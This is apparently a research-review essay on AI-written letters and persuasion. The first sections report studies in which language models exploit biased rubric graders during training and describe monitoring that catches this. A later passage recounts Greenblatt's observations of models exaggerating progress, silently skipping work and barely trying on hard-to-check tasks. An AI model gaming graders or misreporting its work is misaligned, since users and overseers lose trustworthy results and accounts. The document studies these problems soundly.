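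$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues tried each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions.

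The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The model began exploiting blessings at about step 68, particular words at about steps 91 and 116, and self-praise only at about steps 460 and 478.

The early shortcuts tended to be features that already appeared alongside good answers. In the first 60 steps on health questions, successful answers were about as likely as unsuccessful ones to contain a blessing (an odds ratio of 1.02) but less likely to contain self-praise (0.57). Training that rewards good answers also tends to reinforce whatever usually comes with them. In letters, a stock line such as "I hope you are keeping well" might spread this way if the marker slightly favoured it.

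Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on WritingBench, whose tasks none of them had trained on. Qwen3-4B scored 4.5 out of 10 before training and between 3.3 and 4.0 after training with a planted bias. Training without a planted bias also lowered its score, to 4.4 in the instruction-following run and 4.1 in the health run, so some of the decline came from the training itself.

The shortcuts were easier to spot by comparing responses from different points in training than by looking at single responses. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training records without telling it about the bias or showing it the clean scores. The agent compared early and late responses to estimate when the exploitation began, and was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this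 comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Still, a developer who trains a model on letters could easily compare some from the start and end of training.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues suggest making shortcuts less dependable through *Rubric Dropout*, which adds no work for the marker. At each training step, the program ignores a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. All responses to a request are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the program can still compare them fairly.

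The idea is that dropout adds more noise to a lead that depends on one criterion than to a lead spread over several. Let $d_k$ be the number of points by which a letter beats its group's average on criterion $k$. If the program drops each criterion with probability $f$, the letter's total lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2.$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and two letters each lead by four points, one with all four points on a single criterion and the other with one point on each of four criteria. The mean lead falls to two points for both, but the variance is 4 for the first letter and 1 for the second. Training should then reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that raises the score on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have shown that dropout works this way.

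They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the marker. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to questions from other collections. The results for the largest model, with eight billion parameters, were:

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Best score (%) | Average score, steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
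| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the later decline smaller but didn't prevent it. On science questions, training on the full rubric and stopping at the best point would have produced a much better model than using dropout and carrying on. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can tell when to stop. On medical questions, dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

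The medical gains are also uncertain, because nearly every setting had only one training run. The largest gain was three points, for the four-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% with none dropped. Yang and colleagues ran that dropout setting twice, and the other run averaged 23.1%, showing no gain. The science gains for the eight-billion-parameter model were larger, but they have no repeat run.

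A variant called *Block Dropout* removes similar criteria together. If "is courteous" and "keeps a friendly tone" are separate criteria, a 50% chance of dropping each one independently removes both only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a pair removes both 50% of the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two repeated runs, and Block Dropout did not beat the stronger one.

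Neither version can supply a criterion that nobody wrote, and both may drop the check on false statements at some steps. Yang and colleagues mention a version that never drops certain criteria, but they didn't test it. For a letter, truthfulness would be an obvious criterion to keep.

### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues change the rubric in a planned order. Their experiments are closer to letter writing than the medical ones because they used short stories, though a story, unlike a letter, has no particular recipient.

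Training begins with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. The program adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, ending with originality. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The interval came from an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point gives the model something new to improve before it overdoes the old one.

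The method also compares stories in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. An unchanged copy of the starting model compares each of eight stories with the other seven on every active criterion. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of those comparisons it wins.

GPT-5.2 then compared stories by the trained models with stories by the starting model, Qwen3-4B, on a test called FictionBench:

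| Training method | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Full rubric, separate marks | 57.5% |
| Full rubric with random dropout, separate marks | 65.7% |
| Full rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, separate marks | 55.7% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

On this test, most of the improvement seems to come from the pairwise comparisons. Adding criteria gradually brought no improvement with separate marks, but added about four points with comparisons. On HealthBench, by contrast, adding general criteria gradually raised the gain from 8.3% to 13.4% with separate marks, and pairwise comparisons raised it only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to mark separately because they are more factual.

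The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter much. Three random orders won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of comparisons, so there is no sign that the planned order was better.

The study also had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, which implies a kappa of about 0.53. This is much better evidence of an improvement than another AI score, but the annotators compared the trained model only with the untrained one. The result doesn't show whether readers would prefer its stories to those from ordinary rubric training or dropout.

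### Whether a second AI judge is an adequate test

Yang and colleagues rely on their second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly to show a change over time. If it always marked five points too low, that constant error couldn't make its scores fall during training while the first judge's scores rose. A growing gap between two judges is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong.

The argument doesn't cover errors that change as the writing changes. For example, if both judges like long answers, both may give higher scores as the answers get longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a second judge's errors could depend on what the model writes.

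A stronger judge may also be no closer to human opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their models matched experts' pass-or-fail decisions by averaging the F1 scores for passes and failures. On medical criteria, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training marker, scored 80.2. So when that marker and the panel disagreed, the panel wasn't necessarily right. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker marker, scored 76.3, so there is more reason to trust the panel over it.

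A second judge that uses the same rubric also can't detect problems the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found the fall in overall quality only because they asked for an overall judgement as well. A second AI judge can warn of problems during training, but it can't adequately test whether a remedy produces better letters. For that, a developer would also need human judges who have the senders' records and don't know which training method produced each letter.

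### Greenblatt's claim about hard-to-check writing

The experiments above used small models, and commercial developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether the same thing happens in their models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks it probably does. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he argues that models often try to look successful by exaggerating what they have done, playing down problems, and stopping early while claiming to have finished. On tasks that are very hard to check, including conceptual and writing tasks, he says they often seem to "barely try at all".

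His evidence comes mainly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and from what other users have told him. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. When he used other AI systems as reviewers, they sometimes accepted misleading accounts of the work, and they were much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell them what kind to look for.

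Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning with poor grading on hard-to-check tasks. The rubric experiments make this plausible, since the models in them learned to satisfy a grader without satisfying a better judge. But he doesn't have access to the training records that could confirm it. He also expects "barely trying" to have partly separate causes.

Greenblatt acknowledges that many people, especially at AI companies, disagree with him and think current models are well aligned, meaning that they really try to do what they are supposed to do. He also says that Anthropic's reports on the two models would lead readers to expect much better behaviour than he saw. Part of the difference may arise because he often gives the models long, difficult tasks to complete without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when people work closely with a model on ordinary programming.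 A tenant who asks for a one-page letter and reads the result is also using a model very differently from how he typically does.

Another objection is that a model may write a weak letter because it can't write a better one. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell a lack of ability from misalignment, and for writing he gives a general impression rather than a comparison of texts. A researcher could ask for the same letters with and without a warning that an expert will check every sentence, then have readers compare them without knowing which is which. If the warning made the letters much better, the model could have written better ones without it. If it made no difference, the cause could still be either a lack of ability or misalignment.

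He published the post in April 2026, and both models now have successors. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is difficult.

His experience with reviewers suggests that the tenant should ask about a specific fault. "Which statements in this letter did I not give you?" is a better question than "Is this letter good?", though she would still have to check the answer against her sent folder.

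## Predicting which letter will persuade

The tenant most wants to know which draft is more likely to get her boiler repaired and 150 off the rent. She could ask several landlords how convincing they find each draft and send the one with the higher average rating. People who design health campaigns often choose between messages this way.

Such ratings measure *perceived persuasiveness*, which is how persuasive readers say a message is. The tenant cares about the *measured effect*, which is how much a message changes belief or behaviour in an experiment. Ratings help her choose only if higher-rated messages also tend to have larger effects. The research on this covers health and political messages, so it is only indirect evidence about letters.

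### Right in 58% of pairs

In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. He also compared how messages ranked by rating and by effect within each of 35 studies. The average rank correlation was −0.05, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

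If the 151 pairs were independent, a result of 58% would be compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 66%, so this doesn't prove that ratings are worthless.

The experiments can also get the order wrong, especially when two messages are almost equally effective. Suppose ratings pick the truly better message with probability $a$, an experiment does so with probability $b$, and their errors are unrelated. They will then agree in a share

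$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of pairs. If both are right 70% of the time, they agree in 58%. Ratings might therefore be a somewhat better guide than the review suggests, though still not one the tenant should rely on heavily.

### Comparing people and comparing messages

Some findings are more favorable to ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41, after an upward adjustment for imprecise questionnaires, between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. Noar and colleagues later reviewed six studies that followed people who had seen anti-smoking messages. People who rated the messages higher were more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and to try to quit or succeed in quitting (0.20).

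O'Keefe replied in 2019 that these correlations compare people, whereas someone choosing a message has to compare messages. He made up an example with three messages, each read by four people:

| Message | Ratings by its four readers | Effects on the same readers | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
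| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

Across the 12 readers, ratings and effects correlate at 0.96. But the messages rank A, B, C by rating and C, B, A by effect, so anyone who chose the top-rated message would get the least effective one.

To see how this can happen, let $x_{ij}$ be the rating that reader $i$ gives message $j$, and $y_{ij}$ the effect on that reader. The numerator of the correlation splits into two parts:

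$$\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar x)(y_{ij}-\bar y) = \underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)(y_{ij}-\bar y_j)}_{\text{readers of the same message: } 1500} + \underbrace{4\sum_j(\bar x_j-\bar x)(\bar y_j-\bar y)}_{\text{averages of the messages: } -32}$$

The ratings and the effects each have a total squared variation of $1500 + 32$, so their correlation is $(1500-32)/(1500+32) = 0.96$. Only the −32, which comes from differences between messages, matters for choosing a message. It barely changes the correlation because the readers differ from one another far more than the messages do.

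The correlation would be little help even if finding a message convincing made people act on it. Statistical analyses of fear appeals in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* favoured that direction of cause. O'Keefe's numbers are also consistent with it. Each reader's effect equals the rating minus 4 for message A and the rating plus 4 for message C, as if each message also influenced readers in a way they didn't notice. A deadline in the second line of Draft B might have this kind of influence, prompting a busy landlord to act even though he finds the letter rather curt.

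O'Keefe suggests another reason why people's ratings predict what they do. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find almost any anti-smoking advert convincing, and then quit as planned. A committed smoker may dismiss the same adverts and keep smoking. Ratings would then predict who quits even if no advert had any effect. In several studies, smokers who already planned to quit did tend to rate such adverts more highly. Similarly, a landlord who has already called a plumber may find both of the tenant's drafts reasonable.

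### The case for ratings

O'Keefe's example shows that a correlation across people can mislead. The evidence that it usually does is his 2018 review, whose conclusion other researchers disputed. Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a campaign can work better than no campaign even if a rejected advert would have worked better still.

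Some of the dispute depends on what the raters are asked. They can judge the message itself ("this letter is convincing") or its effect on them ("this letter would make me book a plumber"). *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of question in a trial with 1,514 American adolescents, who watched either adverts against vaping or control videos over three weeks. The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos, and the adolescents who watched the adverts ended the trial less susceptible to vaping. Early ratings predicted susceptibility at every later visit. Ratings of the likely effect on behaviour accounted for much more of the adverts' benefit than ratings of the message did.

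Ma and colleagues conclude that ratings may help to select better messages. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relies on persuasiveness ratings, goes further and treats the trial as evidence against the critics. That is too strong, because the trial compared adverts with control videos and not with rival adverts. The adverts beat the control videos on both ratings and measured effect, but the tenant is comparing two letters that both ask for a repair, which is much harder.

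### Political professionals

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who write persuasive messages for a living are better than ordinary readers at choosing the ones that will persuade. It used 172 messages on 21 American political issues, such as border security and student debt.

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment with 23,167 people that measured how political messages affected opinions. The messages came from real sources, including voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One argued for legalising cannabis by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it. Some participants read messages on three issues and others read none, and everyone then gave their opinions on the issues.

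Next, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance, even though 91% of the practitioners were directly involved in developing messages. Practitioners with long experience or expertise in an issue did no better.

The public also expected the messages to have much larger effects than they did. Once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. The practitioners seem to have been more realistic about how little a message usually persuades people, without knowing which messages would persuade more.

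The tenant has one advantage over these forecasters because she has dealt with her landlord before, whereas they were predicting average effects on strangers. If the landlord has ignored friendly emails and answered blunt ones, that history may be more useful to her than a professional's general sense of what works.

### Smaller errors don't mean better choices

In another study, experts were clearly better forecasters than the public, but their advantage is of little use for choosing a message. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person made 56 predictions, covering four outcomes for each message, including intentions to wear a mask and signing a pledge, separately for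 Republicans and Democrats.

The researchers expressed effects in standard deviations and scored each prediction by its squared error,

$$(\text{predicted effect} - \text{measured effect})^2.$$

Academics and practitioners had smaller errors than laypeople, by an average of 0.29 and 0.25 respectively. But most of the measured effects were not distinguishable from zero, so a forecaster could do well by predicting small effects. Suppose none of the seven messages works. Someone who predicts an effect of 0.1 for every message has a squared error of 0.01, and someone who predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, though neither has predicted which message is best.

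When Dimant and colleagues averaged everyone's forecasts, the correlation with the 56 measured effects was −0.03. A separate analysis of individual forecasts found a very small positive association. For Democrats alone, the correlation between the averaged forecasts and the measured effects was −0.63, though the researchers hadn't planned that test.

The near-zero result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, because if the measured effects differ mostly by chance, even a perfect judge of messages would predict them badly.

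The same people were quite good at predicting how Republicans and Democrats would respond without any of the seven messages. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.82 with the results. They knew roughly what people already thought, but not what would persuade them. The tenant's friends might similarly be able to guess whether her landlord fixes boilers promptly, and still have no idea which draft would speed up the repair.

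### Four messages that did well in a pretest

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* (Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023) reports a study from early in the pandemic that followed the procedure the tenant is considering. The researchers collected 56 short messages, 31 based on persuasion research and 25 written by members of the public. In two pretests, 1,596 people rated the messages' persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The researchers then tested four top-rated messages against a plain public health message in three experiments.

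Participants first reported how often they took precautions such as wearing a mask. They then read one message and reported what they intended to do next. The table shows each message's advantage over the plain one. The first experiment used a different scale from the other two, so only the order of the messages can be compared between it and the others.

| Message | Advantage in ratings | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
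|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the sacrifices of health workers | 0.54 | 0.010 | 2.47 | −0.77 |
| Don't overwhelm hospitals | 0.46 | 0.070 | 1.76 | Not tested |
| A young patient's story | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Protect vulnerable people | 0.29 | 0.034 | 1.11 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, reading any of the messages seemed to help compared with reading nothing, although the result for the health workers message was not statistically significant. None of the four did significantly better than the plain message, but in the second experiment the health workers message did. About two weeks later, Pink and colleagues repeated that comparison under nearly identical conditions, and the advantage disappeared.

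The messages, including the plain one, form ten pairs. The pretest ratings put six of these pairs in the right order according to the first experiment and nine according to the second. A researcher who had stopped after the second experiment could have reported that the ratings were 90% accurate. But most of the differences between messages were too small for either experiment to measure reliably, so both scores depend heavily on luck.

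This was also a demanding test, because all four messages were rated near the top. Many others were rated significantly below the plain message, including ones that compared the pandemic to a war or threatened people with fines. Pink and colleagues didn't test the effects of those messages, so ratings may still help rule out bad ones. The tenant might learn more from asking whether either draft would annoy a landlord than from asking which is more persuasive.

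### When the difference is small

A common explanation for these failures is that the choice between two competent messages often matters little. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. Some options were better on average, but the differences were small and a writer couldn't count on them.

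*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* describes an earlier review that found a median effect of $r = 0.11$. If readers' responses follow a bell curve with the same spread for both messages, this means that a random reader of the better message is more persuaded than a random reader of the worse one about 56% of the time. So even if the tenant knew which style of letter worked better on average, she would know little about how her own landlord would respond.

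Her drafts may differ by more than this, because the studies varied one feature at a time, whereas Draft A and Draft B differ in length, warmth and, before she corrected it, truthfulness. A landlord who catches a tenant in a false claim may react much more strongly than a reader who sees a story instead of a statistic.

Developers have more reason to care about small effects, since a slight improvement in each letter may add up over millions. Instead of asking how persuasive a letter is, they could measure what its readers intend to do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. For the boiler letter, a developer could show each landlord only one draft and ask what they would do in the next two weeks. But the developer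 would need more than 300 landlords for each draft to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $r = 0.11$.

### Forecasts from language models

A model could replace those landlords in two ways. In a direct forecast, the developer gives the model both drafts and asks which would lead more landlords to arrange a repair. With *simulated readers*, the developer prompts the model to play many different landlords, perhaps varying their age, finances and number of flats. Each simulated landlord reads one draft and reports what they would do, and a program compares the average response to each draft.

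Simulating thousands of landlords is easy and reduces random variation in the answers, but all the answers depend on the same model's representation of how landlords behave. If the model overestimates how much landlords value warmth, a thousand simulated landlords will repeat that error, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. The same problem occurs in a large human panel whose members share a bias.

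It also matters what the model is predicting. The LLM judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority of readers on 72% of pairs of arguments, but this was a success at predicting readers' judgements and not at predicting changes in what they believed or did. Suppose a model predicts which message readers will rate higher 72% of the time, and the higher-rated message is the more effective one 58% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model picks the more effective message in

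$$0.72 \times 0.58 + 0.28 \times 0.42 \approx 54\%$$

of pairs. A model that forecasts effects directly might do better, because it doesn't have to go through readers' opinions. The poor record of human forecasters doesn't settle that either way.

A high overall correlation between predicted and actual persuasive effects would not show that a model can choose the better of two letters, and neither does an LLM judge's success at ranking models. Suppose opinion moves easily on some issues and hardly at all on others, so that the variance in effects between issues is four times the variance between messages on the same issue. A model that predicts only the average effect for each issue will achieve a correlation of $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$, but it can't do better than chance at choosing between two messages on the same issue, such as the tenant's two drafts about the boiler.

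A fair test would therefore count how often the model picks the more effective of two messages written for the same purpose. The developer should use experiments whose results the model couldn't have read during training, and report results separately for pairs where the experiment found a clear difference. The developer would need about 300 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 58% of the time from one that is guessing.

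## Measuring what a letter brings about

Forecasts of persuasion are so unreliable that a developer who wants to know which of two letters works better may have to send both and count the results. The tenant can't do this, because her landlord will read only one letter, but she can learn something from experiments with other people's letters.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an advice service sends repair requests for thousands of tenants. It wants to choose between a warm template, based on Draft A without the invented letters, and a blunt one based on Draft B. The test has four steps:

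1. The service decides what to count, such as a reply from the landlord within 14 days.
2. For each tenant, a program picks one of the two templates at random.
3. The program fills in the tenant's details and sends the letter.
4. After 14 days, the service compares the share of landlords who replied to each template.

Assigning the templates at random makes the two groups of landlords alike on average. If tenants picked their own templates, those with reasonable landlords might prefer the warm one, and it would get more replies for that reason alone.

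Deciding in advance what to count stops the service from trying one outcome after another until the templates happen to differ by luck.

Replies are easy to count, but a landlord's reply may be a refusal. Repairs and rent reductions are closer to what tenants want. To count them, the service has to ask tenants what happened, and tenants who got their money may be more willing to answer.

### How many letters it takes

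Suppose 10% of landlords reply to the blunt template and 12% to the warm one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of letters needed for each template is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.1956}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the reply rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The total is about 7,700 letters. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, telling 11% from 10% takes about 14,700 letters per template, whereas telling 20% from 10% takes fewer than 200.

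A test like this can help the service choose a template, but it reveals little about any one landlord. Let $a$ be the share of landlords who would reply only to the warm letter and $b$ the share who would reply only to the blunt one. The test estimates only

$$a - b = 0.02.$$

Perhaps $b$ is zero, so that warmth persuades two landlords in 100 to reply and discourages nobody. Or perhaps $a$ is 12% and $b$ is 10%, so that every landlord who answers one letter would have ignored the other. The reply rates would be the same in both cases, and the tenant still wouldn't know which kind of landlord she has.

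### What campaigns gain from testing

Political campaigns run many such tests, though on adverts rather than letters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that left-leaning American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, which tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. The analysis drew on the testing company's complete archive, so the campaigns couldn't leave out their failures.

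| Election | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, lower offices | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, lower offices | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last column determines how much a campaign can gain from testing. Suppose the adverts' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a campaign measures each one with a standard error of $s$. If it tests five adverts and runs the one that scores highest, its average gain over picking one at random is

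$$1.16 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}.$$

With a standard error of one point, the gain is about 1.5 points for the 2018 adverts but only 0.1 points for the 2020 presidential adverts, which are so similar that luck mostly determines the winner.

Even a small gain can matter to a campaign that shows its advert to millions of people. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was to spend over 10% of the media budget on experiments. But the effects were measured in surveys taken straight after people saw the adverts, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field.

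They also looked for features that made adverts work, such as a negative tone, new facts or testimonials. None reliably predicted success, and features that did so in the 2018 races for lower offices did not in 2020. The advice service might therefore have to repeat its test from time to time, since a template that works on landlords this year may not work next year.

### AI-written emails to state legislators

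Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a field experiment of this kind in 2020 with GPT-3, a model now far out of date. They describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3 generated new letters from these examples. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, alternating between human and AI letters.

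*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators replied to 15.4% of the AI-written emails and 17.3% of the human-written ones. With about 16,000 emails of each kind, the experiment was large enough to detect such a small gap. Reply rates were almost the same for gun control and health, but about four percentage points lower for AI emails on some other issues, such as policing.

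Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the legislator's office found the email credible. This is reasonable, but a reply doesn't show that anyone read the email carefully or changed a vote. One AI email introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, and at least one legislator noticed the mismatch. Other legislators told the researchers that they looked for local details, which fake emails often lacked.

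A current model would probably avoid the slip about Rebecca Johnson, so the 2020 gap is weak evidence of how today's AI letters would do. The human letters also came from students, and a practised lobbyist might have written better ones.

### Complaints about banks and lenders

The tenant's letter has more in common with a complaint to a bank. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied more than 1.1 million complaints sent from 2015 to 2024 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that requires companies to respond. They ran the complaints through a commercial AI-detection program and counted one as AI-written if the program gave at least a 99% probability that AI wrote it, and as human-written if it gave 5% or less. The share counted as AI-written rose from almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in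 March 2024.

Among the roughly 244,000 complaints filed after the release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49.3% of those written with AI and 39.9% of those written without it. But AI use was not random, so the two groups may have had different kinds of grievance. The odds of relief were 46% higher for the AI complaints before Shin and colleagues adjusted for the date and type of issue, and 22% higher afterward. About half of the gap therefore seems to reflect what people complained about and when.

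To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether people use AI but shouldn't otherwise affect whether they get relief. They chose two characteristics of the complainant's postal area, the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. In its simplest form, the method calculates

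$$\text{effect of AI} = \frac{\text{difference in relief rates between areas}}{\text{difference in AI use between areas}}.$$

If the share of complaints written with AI were 4 percentage points higher in one group of areas than in another, and the relief rate were 0.28 points higher, the estimated effect of AI would be 0.28/0.04, or 7 points. Shin and colleagues used a more elaborate version that also adjusted for income, education and the content of each complaint. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. They also found signs that, without AI, the people who used it would have been less likely than others to get relief.

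One weakness of the method is that dividing by a small number magnifies mistakes. In the invented example, if some unrelated difference between the areas had raised relief by 0.1 points, the estimate would be 2.5 points too high. Before ChatGPT, neither characteristic had a detectable relationship with relief. This supports the method, but the test could easily have missed a difference that small.

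In another of their checks, outcomes improved more after ChatGPT's release in areas where AI-written complaints appeared than in areas where they never did, with a coefficient of 0.057. If this means 5.7 percentage points across all complaints, it is too large for AI writing to explain. When one complaint in ten is AI-written and each gains 6.9 points, the area's average rises by only 0.7 points. Unless the coefficient is on some other scale, something else probably improved outcomes in those areas too.

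Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments in which a total of 1,010 people imagined handling complaints for a company. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints for clarity, coherence or a professional tone without changing the facts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money.

Editing raised the average rating by 0.31 points in the first experiment and by 0.32 in the second, where all participants had worked in finance. The gain was 0.17 in the third, which used different complaints and kept the edited ones from being longer. For comparison, participants in a pilot study rated real complaints that had won money 0.55 points higher than those that hadn't.

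The experiments establish what caused the higher ratings, but no money depended on the participants' decisions. Real money was at stake in the analysis of actual complaints, but the cause is less certain. Together, they are fairly good evidence that clear writing helps a complaint. How far this applies to the tenant is less clear. A bank has to answer the regulator and employs people to do so, whereas her landlord may answer her when he chooses and will still be her landlord afterwards.

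### Single messages about policy

Researchers have done more experiments on political opinions, but these provide only indirect evidence about letters. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested single texts, like letters, rather than conversations. Their three experiments, run in late 2022, involved 4,829 Americans and used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated it again. In the first two experiments, some read a message written by an ordinary person, and others read one that a person had picked from five AI drafts.

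| Message | Gain in support for a smoking ban (points) | Gain in support for an assault weapons ban (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Written by a person | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Picked by a person from five AI drafts | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The gains are relative to people who read a neutral text, such as one about the history of skiing. The AI and human messages did about equally well, and the differences between them were not significant. In the third experiment, AI messages about four other policies raised support by an average of 3.2 points.

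Across the two experiments, the chosen drafts gained 0.9 points more than the unselected AI messages (last row of the table), with a confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 1.9. Picking a draft by eye may therefore help a little or make no difference.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including two comparisons from Bai and colleagues. The average difference, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' $g$), was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a random person who met the AI persuader would be more persuaded than a random person who met the human about 50.6% of the time.

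The results behind that average varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation was not due to chance. Seven of the comparisons used single texts and five used conversations, although the paper gives the numbers as eight and four in its analysis of format. Format alone made no significant difference. When the researchers also accounted for the model and the subject, single texts did much worse than conversations, but they warn that fitting so many factors to 12 results can produce patterns by chance.

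Two of the 12 comparisons, both about vaccination messages, measured how effective readers said the messages were. So even this summary of AI persuasion depends partly on ratings, which are a doubtful guide to what people will do.

### Conversations and donations

AI has a clearer advantage in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader. In the first, on British policy issues, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI models by about 12.9.

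The models seem to have an advantage because they can write so much in a short time. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation correlated strongly with the average change in opinion.

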